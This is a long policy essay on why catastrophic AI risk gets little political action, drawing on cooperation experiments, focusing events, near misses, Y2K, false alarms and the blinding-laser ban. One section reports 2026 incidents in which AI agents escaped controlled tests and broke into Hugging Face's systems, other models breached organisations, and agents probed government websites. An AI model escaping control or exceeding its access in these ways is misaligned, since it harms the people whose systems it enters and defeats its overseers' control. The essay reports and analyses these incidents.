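The later players in this game were living strangers, whose existence did not depend on what the earlier players took. The experiment therefore tests generosity towards people who cannot repay it, and provides little evidence about concern for the unborn. Players also knew exactly how much they could safely take, whereas experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. For campaigners, the experiment still suggests that a majority may already be willing to make a sacrifice, and that a binding rule could achieve more than another attempt to make people care.

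Later experiments broadly support the importance of such rules. A study led by Hauser again found that voting sustained cooperation, and not only because it changed what players expected of each other. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let players punish members of their own group, which was partly successful in promoting cooperation. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, gave participants a 50% chance of passing the resource on to themselves. This made them more cooperative, except when the experimenters also played the sound of people chatting.

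### Does distance explain the lack of concern?

A common explanation for weak concern about the future is psychological distance, meaning how remote an event feels in time, place, social relation or likelihood. Schubert and colleagues mention it among the reasons psychologists have given for inaction on climate change. If this explanation is right, campaigners should make a future disaster feel closer, for example by talking about people's grandchildren.

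The effect of distance in time is hard to isolate because several kinds of distance usually occur together. A flood in 2200 is far off, uncertain and likely to drown strangers, so somebody who ignores it may be responding to the uncertainty rather than the date. Distance in time also explains Coleman and colleagues' results poorly, because their participants thought extinction quite possible within a century but still ranked it low. However, the perceived date may depend on how researchers ask. In an earlier survey that Coleman and colleagues cite, only 3% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less for human extinction.

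People also differ in how far their concern reaches. The psychologists Syropoulos, Law and Young have studied longtermists, who believe that the welfare of distant generations matters a great deal. According to *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*, longtermists show more moral concern than others for both distant generations and present-day outgroups. Concern for future people therefore need not come at the expense of concern for living strangers. But these findings compare people who already hold different beliefs, so they do not show that a campaign could make people longtermists.

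### Does catastrophic AI risk concern future people at all?

Suppose an AI catastrophe came soon enough to kill mainly people alive today. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 1% risk of extinction would mean about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. The non-identity problem does not apply to people alive today, because they exist whatever governments decide and extinction would make them worse off.

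Who an AI catastrophe would harm depends on its form and timing. Mass death short of extinction would fall mainly on people alive at the time. A permanent loss of human control might leave people alive and having children for centuries. Those children would probably not have been born without the catastrophe, so the non-identity problem would apply to them in full. The later any catastrophe comes, the more of today's population will already have died of other causes.

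A campaigner can therefore argue that appeals to later generations are unnecessary. A measure that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation. Even a government that cared only about its own 70 million citizens would save 70,000 of them in expectation. If it was willing to spend $1 million per life, the measure would be worth $70 billion. This argument avoids disputes about future people and suits a public that already thinks of extinction mainly as mass death. But it depends on the 1% figure, since a risk of one in a million would mean only 8,000 expected deaths worldwide. The campaigner also has to count what present people would lose if AI developed more slowly, perhaps including some whom a new medicine would have saved.

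Preventing extinction may be worthwhile even if only present people count, but counting future people changes how much it is worth. Schubert and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives, over a million times the present population. Suppose a $1 billion programme lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Counting only present people, it saves eight lives in expectation, at $125 million each, which few governments would pay. Including Bostrom's future lives, it saves about 10 million, at roughly $100 each. Counting future people also affects which disasters deserve most attention. A catastrophe that kills everybody is a quarter worse than one that kills 80% if only present people count, but it could be thousands of times worse if later generations count too.

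Such figures assume that humanity survives all the other dangers to come. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% every decade, humanity could expect to last only about another thousand years. At roughly today's 130 million births a year, around 130 billion more people would be born, about 16 times the present population rather than a million times. The figures also assume that it is good for happy people to come into existence, which many philosophers deny. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether an additional happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, barely above the midpoint.

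## When accidents change policy

Political scientists have studied what governments did after real disasters to find out what makes legislatures act. They call some of these disasters focusing events, which are sudden, rare, and actually or potentially harmful, and which the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Officials therefore can't choose whether or when to disclose an earthquake, as they can with a problem they learn of privately.

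### From accident to law

Most accounts of how this works go back to John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which built on the "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains conditions that people have come to think the government should fix. The policy stream contains proposals, which experts and interest groups may have worked out years before anybody in power wanted them. The politics stream covers the public mood, elections and who holds office. A policy window is a chance to join all three streams, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note that it is often brief.

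The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. The oil itself killed a great many animals but no people, and within days television viewers were watching rescuers clean seabirds and otters. Congress had been arguing since the 1970s about who should pay for oil spills, and environmental groups already wanted tankers to have double hulls, so proposals already existed. Some people blamed the captain, while others blamed Exxon, the Coast Guard or the design of the ship. Who was blamed mattered for policy, because a court can punish a captain without any new law, but only a regulator can make every shipowner build a second hull. In August 1990, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required double hulls on new tankers.

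Companies that fear regulation also mobilize after an accident. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue at this stage. An oil company can blame a spill on one man's mistake, while its critics call it typical of the industry. If the argument lasts long enough, the policy window may close before anyone wins. Kingdon thought windows closed because officials felt they had dealt with the problem, the news moved on, or a sympathetic minister left office. He also doubted that a single event was usually enough to put an issue on the agenda. It generally had to confirm an existing worry or be followed by similar events.

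### Why earthquakes changed more than hurricanes

The most thorough comparison of focusing events is Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), which covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland relates the attention a disaster receives to the damage and deaths it causes, but also to media coverage, the scope of the disaster, how many people mobilise to discuss it, and their attitude to existing policy.

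Birkland's model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, although hurricanes strike the United States far more often than destructive earthquakes do and, judged by harm alone, would be expected to create at least as much pressure for prevention. He attributed the difference to there being more "politics" in earthquakes. Seismologists and engineers had formed a lobby for safer buildings and in 1977 had won a federal programme to reduce earthquake hazards, while no comparable group lobbied for protection against hurricanes.

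Birkland found that witnesses at congressional hearings about a particular earthquake or hurricane talked mostly about disaster relief. At hearings about no particular event, earthquake witnesses discussed the federal programme instead, while hurricane witnesses still talked about relief. An organised group can therefore keep prevention on the agenda between disasters, when Congress would otherwise hear mostly from people who need money for repairs.

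Unlike natural disasters, oil spills and nuclear accidents leave a company to blame. After a spill, environmental groups can show the public the damage. Radiation is invisible, and by the late 1970s both supporters and opponents of nuclear power had organised, so they could disagree about whether a plant's defences had failed or worked in the same accident.

In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, Birkland later criticised his original models for concentrating on the features of events and leaving out the state of the policy and politics streams. A terrible accident may not change policy if it happens under a hostile government or before anyone has a workable proposal. Research that starts from disasters also can't measure how often governments act without one.

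### Does anyone have to die?

Three well-known cases do not fit the view that governments mainly respond to victims. On that view, a disaster with many victims nearby should change policy more than one with few or none.

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in West Germany and elsewhere gave to pregnant women in the late 1950s. It caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. Only 17 of the known cases were in the United States, where the drug had never gone on general sale because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Meanwhile, Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely because of its high prices, and by June 1962 his reform bill was in serious trouble. In July, the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. Congress passed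 a stronger bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

The new law's main change was to require companies to prove that a drug was effective before selling it. This had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but unsafe. Reformers had wanted this requirement for some time, and the scandal gave them the votes. Victims clearly mattered in this case, since photographs of the children had shocked Americans, but the victims did not have to be American. It probably helped that American parents could easily imagine what would have happened if Kelsey had approved the drug.

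In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died at the time, and people living nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives. The governor advised only pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, but around 140,000 people left. Regulators set new requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, and before the end of the year the industry had founded an institute to inspect its own plants. American regulators did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. The accident doesn't explain all of that gap, because rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already made utilities stop ordering reactors. Even so, an accident that killed nobody had a large effect on policy. Anti-nuclear groups had been protesting for years and were ready to use the accident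 in their campaigns.

COVID-19, by contrast, led to a huge emergency response but much less preparation for the next pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. Governments spent trillions on the emergency, and scientists produced vaccines within a year. President Biden's administration proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan in September 2021, but Congress never provided close to that much. By that month, more than half of US states had passed laws restricting the powers of public health officials. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, but they postponed its most contentious part, on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and the United States did not join.

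The pandemic was also an unusual focusing event. It built up over weeks and lasted for years, so there was no single moment when everyone turned from the emergency to its lessons. Many people came to blame the lockdowns as well as the virus. Campaigners for preparedness could point to millions of victims, but the public wanted to forget the pandemic.

Three famous cases cannot establish how often deaths lead to reform, since other examples could have been chosen, but they do show that deaths are neither necessary nor sufficient for reform. Three Mile Island does not, however, refute the pessimistic argument against campaigns on extreme risks, because that argument's first premise covers visible accidents as well as identified victims.

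### When a near miss reassures people

Near misses seem to offer campaigners a warning without the deaths. In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also misread what was happening. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they noticed the problem in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but the company had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979.

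Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have studied why people draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked participants, including NASA staff, to judge a manager who had cut corners on a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either failed, succeeded, or succeeded only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission had failed.

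In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm might damage it. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms were more willing to drive. They did not think the storm was any less likely, but the same odds felt less dangerous to them.

A safe outcome justifies only a little reassurance. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a part fails on one flight in ten or on one flight in a hundred. After one safe flight, the chance that the higher rate is correct falls only from 50% to about 48%. If they then find the part damaged after landing, they should be more worried than before the flight. NASA had seen damaged seals on shuttle flights that landed safely, and the safe landings made the damage seem acceptable until it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

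In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more precautions after a near miss they saw as a disaster that almost happened, but fewer after one they saw as a disaster that did not happen. Most of these experiments used imaginary decisions, such as whether to insure a house against a hurricane, so they are only indirect evidence about legislatures. But they do suggest that campaigners should explain how close a near miss came to disaster, because the company involved will usually have good reason to stress that its safeguards worked.

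### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from a controlled test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Neither company knew at first, as The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

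Other disclosures followed. At the end of July, the AI company Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them months earlier, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. Nobody died in these incidents, so no bereaved relatives could testify, unlike in cases where families have blamed a chatbot for a death.

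These incidents were sudden, unusual and harmful, but there was very little to film, and the public learned about them in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and the detailed reports appeared in late August.

As evidence about catastrophic AI risk, the breaches fit both readings that Tinsley and her colleagues describe, and they cannot show on their own which is right. An optimist can say that the companies found the problem, contained it and published what they learned. A pessimist can reply that the agents were inside somebody else's systems before their owners noticed, and that more capable agents might do much worse.

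A good deal happened in the following weeks, though not all of it was a response to the incidents.

| Response in 2026 | Date | Did it follow from the incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | Announced 18 August | Largely, though OpenAI was also worried about its next model's hacking ability |
| Anthropic suspends outside cybersecurity tests | Announced 31 August | Yes, after its own models' breaches |
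| Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | September | Yes, the inquiry is about Hugging Face |
| Heads of AI companies call for slower development | From 12 September | Partly; they were also worried about how fast AI was advancing |
| OpenAI pauses more of its work on its most capable models | Late September | Yes, but after later incidents |
| President Trump and six companies sign a White House accord | 29 September | Unclear |
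| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry into AI companies | 30 September | Not originally |

According to Axios, the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Officials confirmed the inquiry after a summer of bad news, so it is easy to mistake for a response to that disclosure. It is harder to tell what prompted the White House accord, which came soon after both the incidents and the companies' own calls for restraint. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

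Senator Bernie Sanders wanted far more. As The Blaze reported in *Poll* (2026), he proposed a bill in September to ban the development of artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), and Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. In Kingdon's terms, there was now a recognised problem and at least one proposal, but the politics stream was unfavourable. Supporters of binding rules faced a president who opposed slowing down and a House of Representatives in recess until November. When the thalidomide story broke, by contrast, Kefauver's bill was already before Congress and the president was willing to sign it.

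The companies' pauses still count against the most pessimistic view, because the companies lost time in a very competitive industry even though nobody had died. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to start again, and OpenAI's first pause lasted only two weeks.

### Did the public become more worried?

Before the July breach, the magazine The Argument hosted a discussion in which the analyst Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI a more salient issue, and worried that it would take a crisis. The magazine's director of political data compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

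The clearest comparison over time comes from a question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% of Americans said it would do more harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). The figure was 55% by March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026) and 53% at the end of September, after the breaches (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The whole increase therefore came before the breaches. The question is an imperfect measure, since someone could be newly afraid of escaped agents and still find AI useful at work.

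The Straits Times reports that in another series of polls, by Reuters/Ipsos, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was of similar size, the three-point rise could easily be chance. The August poll was also too late to serve as a baseline, because the breach happened in July.

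By September, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll described by The Blaze, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But even after a summer of news about agents that had escaped from tests, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents.

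Worry has also grown much more among liberals than among conservatives. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. These figures cover three years, so they cannot isolate the effect of one summer, but they make it unlikely that the breaches caused a large rise in concern among conservatives. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If AI becomes a party issue, people on each side may mostly see the next incident as confirming what they already believe, much as happened with COVID-19.

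Support for regulation was strong after the incidents. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. In an October poll covered in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Again, much of this support predated the incidents. In March, 74% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* (2026).

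Even where worry did increase in September, the breaches may not have been the reason. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned publicly over the danger of extinction, and the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about those calls. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* refers to a week of warnings rather than to any accident. This might encourage campaigners, since an insider's warning is a preventive claim and needs no victim. But the insiders spoke two months after the Hugging Face attack, and people might have taken them less seriously without it.

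The incidents seem to have done least to raise the salience of AI. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), based on a survey that finished on 4 October, reported that half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 73% about the price of food and consumer goods and 74% about petrol and energy. Later that month, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. On the eve of the November elections, AI was still well behind the economy and living costs, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

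AI was competing with other major issues for public attention that autumn, and an issue can become more important to people without overtaking inflation. Still, Pew's figures on energy give some idea of what a sharp rise in public concern looks like. The share of Americans who were very concerned about petrol and energy prices rose from 43% in January, before the conflict with Iran, to 74% by October. Drivers saw the new price every time they filled the tank, whereas hardly anyone outside the organisations involved had felt any effect from the AI breaches.

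## What the absence of harm proves, and why prevention earns little credit

The AI breaches of 2026 killed nobody, so sceptics can still say that AI has never caused a catastrophe. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before, and the base rate of human extinction is zero. Past warnings have also been wrong. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened by claiming that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and they did not. Sceptics add that experts tend to exaggerate the dangers in their own field, and that forecasts lose most of their value beyond about ten years. They conclude that a danger without victims is probably small, and that governments should deal with harms they can observe.

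A lack of past harm can be good evidence that a risk is low. Our species has lasted about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If volcanoes, asteroids and other natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping it out each century, the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a trillion, so the natural risk is almost certainly much lower. Failed predictions also count as evidence, especially confident ones that gave a date. But someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance expects it not to happen, so a decade without it is only weak evidence against their estimate.

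### What a quiet decade proves

Bayes' rule shows how weak it is. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a hazard exists and that, if it does, it has a 10% chance of striking in any decade. A quiet decade is then 90% likely if the hazard exists and certain if it doesn't. After one quiet decade, the probability that the hazard exists is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 47%.

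The next table repeats the calculation for rarer and more frequent hazards, always starting from 50%.

| Chance of striking per decade, if the hazard exists | After 1 quiet decade | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 49% | 47% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% | 0.1% |

A century without harm practically rules out a hazard that strikes every other decade on average, but it is only weak evidence against one that strikes once in a thousand years. If a hazard would have a 10% chance of striking each decade, and we start with a 50% probability that it exists, it would take 28 decades without harm to bring that probability below 5%.

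Extinction adds a difficulty, because nobody survives to record it. Any observer would find that humanity had survived so far, however high the risk had been. This also weakens the calculation about 3,000 centuries, though philosophers disagree about how much. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying other species, or lesser disasters that left survivors.

A new technology also has no long record. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. After *n* years without it, the chance that it happens in the next year is 1 in (*n* + 2). For a three-year-old technology, that is one in five. The figure shows how little three years can rule out, though it should not be taken as a forecast. If the technology is also becoming more powerful, we can infer even less about its later years from the early ones without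 harm.

None of this shows that the risk from AI is high. The 50% in the example was an assumption, and someone who starts at one in a million will stay close to that. Campaigners therefore have to defend their starting estimate by explaining how a catastrophe would happen and why existing safeguards would fail. Sceptics can fairly reply that people can imagine more disasters than any government could afford to prevent.

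### Why voters reward relief

Even if campaigners win that argument, they are asking politicians to spend money on prevention that nobody will see if it works. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward such spending by comparing federal spending on natural disasters with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 US counties. Because they looked at changes within each county, lasting differences between counties could not explain the results.

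When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

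Healy and Malhotra also estimated that an extra 1% of preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, was associated with about 0.1% less damage in the next four-year election cycle. That is a saving of $49 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Counting later years, and allowing for interest and for defences wearing out, they put the total at about $15 per dollar. These figures are averages, and the next dollar would probably save less, since governments tend to pay for the most urgent projects first. The estimates are also imprecise. Given their standard error, the saving within one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar.

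Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. They gave no detectable credit for money that helped a whole community, such as grants to clear debris. So they may have been responding to the payments more than to anyone's suffering. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so nobody knows whether voters would reward preventive payments too. Presidents also sent more relief to counties that already supported them. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for each county's previous vote, but data of this kind can't completely separate cause from effect.

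Living through a disaster does not seem to make people more supportive of prevention. Washington University in St. Louis' *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who found that people in areas prone to fires or hurricanes were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people with little exposure to disasters. They attributed opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information about what it achieves. This casts some doubt on the view that campaigns fail mainly because they lack past victims, since even disaster survivors may prefer relief.

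Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Legislators typically assume that the public prefers relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022). Voters' support for preparedness is consistent with the election results, because a voter can value a levee without knowing which politician paid for it.

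### The prevention paradox

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a related problem in public health, the prevention paradox. It arises when a measure such as compulsory seatbelts or mass immunisation brings large benefits to a community but offers little to each person who takes part (Thompson 2016). Suppose a rule cuts the yearly risk of death from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 for ten million people. It saves about 500 lives a year, but the people it saves don't know who they are. In a given year, 19,999 out of every 20,000 people who follow the rule notice the inconvenience and gain nothing except a lower risk.

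During COVID-19, commentators often used "prevention paradox" to describe a different problem from Rose's. Once people have prevented a disaster, it looks as if it was never going to happen. This problem can occur without Rose's. If engineers strengthen the dam above a village just before a flood that would have burst it, every villager benefits greatly, so Rose's paradox does not arise. But unless someone can show that the old dam would have failed, the villagers may still resent paying for the work.

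### The year 2000 problem

The hardest case to judge is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers stored years as two digits. A computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate somebody's age or debts. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* explains that programmers had expected the fault to disappear as owners updated their machines and software. By the late 1990s, it had not. Governments and companies spent between $300 billion and $500 billion preparing, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste*, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

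One reading is that the repairs worked. The Senate committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000). The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under United Nations auspices, said the fault would have "significantly disrupted everyday life in many parts of the world" if nobody had dealt with it. Both bodies had helped to lead the effort, so they had an interest in calling it a success. But the fault did cause some failures. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said the press had underreported failures abroad because many people were too embarrassed to mention theirs (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

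The other reading is that the world paid for a false alarm. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less to prepare than the United States and also had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on computers, or benefited from software that American companies had already fixed. Slate notes that the committee avoided the question of whether the money was well spent in its last report, and that no other official or academic body had investigated since. People who had worried about Y2K mostly stopped talking about it.

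The quiet New Year could not show whether the fault had been serious. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the fault was serious or trivial, and that repairs would prevent a serious fault from causing harm 90% of the time. A quiet night then lowers the probability that the fault was serious from 50% to 47%, by the same calculation as for the quiet decade. The countries that did little provide better evidence. If a serious fault would have left them unharmed only 20% of the time, their quiet night lowers the probability further, to about 15%. But the two sides dispute that 20%, because it depends on how similar those countries were to the United States.

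Both readings can be partly right, since some of the repairs were clearly necessary and some of the money was probably wasted. Y2K was also easier to test than extinction risks are, because engineers knew the cause and the date and could set a computer's clock forward to see what failed. Those tests are much better evidence that the fault was real than what did or didn't happen when the date changed.

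### Do repeated warnings stop working?

People may stop listening to campaigners who warn for years about something that doesn't happen. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, the flood siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, and one resident told Nautilus that she no longer trusts it. She said that if it sounded again, she would wait to find out whether the danger was real, although she knew that waiting was probably wrong.

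Most of the research concerns tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates, even after allowing for the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done during recent warnings, and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. Yet nearly two-thirds of respondents thought false alarms were rare where they lived, and this perception was unrelated to whether they took shelter. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result, and noted that most earlier work on hurricanes and floods had found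 no such effect.

*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false-alarm rate did not predict who took protective action, but people who thought false alarms were frequent were more likely to act. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* found that people in Japan's Kyushu region were less likely to evacuate if they thought false alarms were frequent.

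It is hard to establish cause and effect from surveys, because places with many false alarms also differ in other ways. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, therefore ran an experiment in Britain. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants decided how many points to offer for protection against extreme weather. The researchers randomly gave some participants accurate forecasts and others forecasts that gave mistaken warnings in nearly half of the seasons. Participants who had received false alarms offered less when another warning came, but this effect was small compared with the effect of the probability stated in the forecast.

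The cry-wolf effect is therefore probably real in some settings, but smaller and less reliable than campaigners or their critics often suppose. Weather warnings also differ from warnings about extinction. A tornado warning covers one area for a short time, so everyone can soon see whether it was false. People can't check a 10% risk over a century in this way, although many will treat each uneventful year as a failed prediction. Campaigners can limit the loss of trust by stating probabilities and avoiding confident dates. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also recommends openness from the agencies that issue warnings, which can reduce scepticism.

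### When prevention pays politically

Governments do fund prevention, which is a serious objection to reading too much into the election results. They pay for fire brigades, vaccines and aircraft inspections, and they have banned blinding laser weapons and searched for dangerous asteroids without waiting for a catastrophe. If prevention never benefited politicians, little of this would exist.

Prevention earns more credit when the public can see it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent heavily on airport security, which passengers meet every time they fly. Healy and Malhotra suspect that this visibility may have led to too much spending. Giving prevention a local presence may also earn it credit. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and worked directly with local leaders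 and businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties might explain that. The next administration cancelled the programme in 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck one of the areas it had helped.

Prevention can also earn credit when someone else suffers the disaster, which is how thalidomide made Frances Kelsey famous. Californians had heard repeated warnings about their levees, but they approved $4.1 billion for flood defences only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, with 64% in favour. Even in Los Angeles County, which would gain little directly, 67% voted for the measure. A lesser AI disaster in one country could similarly increase support for prevention in others.

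Healy and Malhotra studied public spending, whereas companies would pay most of the cost of AI safety rules, at least at first. Voters might therefore reward a politician for imposing such rules even if they would not reward one for building a levee. However, the companies have more reason than ordinary taxpayers to organise against the cost.

Attention also fades quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern, although that question allowed only one answer. Even securing funding while people still care may not be enough. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a project to strengthen the city's levees. It was due to finish in 1978 but was still incomplete when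 Katrina struck in 2005.

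## Rules adopted before the first victim

Governments do not always wait for victims before restricting a weapon. In September 1995, they met in Vienna to review the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms causing needless or indiscriminate harm. Their two main tasks were to tighten the rules on landmines, which had killed or maimed civilians in dozens of countries, and to consider restricting lasers designed to blind soldiers. Campaigners could not identify any soldier whom such a laser had blinded. Yet according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the conference completed only the work on lasers.

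### The ban on blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland tried to outlaw blinding laser weapons in 1986. A few interested states objected, and most of the others had never heard of the weapons and thought they were science fiction. This account comes from *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and she took part in the later negotiations.

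The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Some governments argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him, so one meeting brought together surgeons and psychiatrists to compare blindness with other war injuries. In 1994, the ICRC published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover showing soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Although the weapon was new, anyone could imagine the injury by closing their eyes. IPS, a news agency, reported at the time that a military psychologist working with the ICRC had found that soldiers especially feared losing their sight. The World Blind Union and the Blinded Veterans Association also joined the campaign, so people who had lost their sight in other ways stood in for the soldiers whom lasers might blind.

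Many officials still doubted that anybody would build the weapons soon. Then, in spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, promising in a leaflet that it would "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to order a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thought these two products helped the campaign by ending many ministries' indifference.

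At a preparatory meeting in January, the United States was the only country to oppose a new protocol outright. In May, Human Rights Watch identified ten American laser programmes, many of them previously secret. The group had used freedom of information law to obtain the Army's legal review of the rifle laser, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In July, 51 members of Congress asked the Pentagon to change its position, and the Pentagon did so on 1 September, three weeks before the conference.

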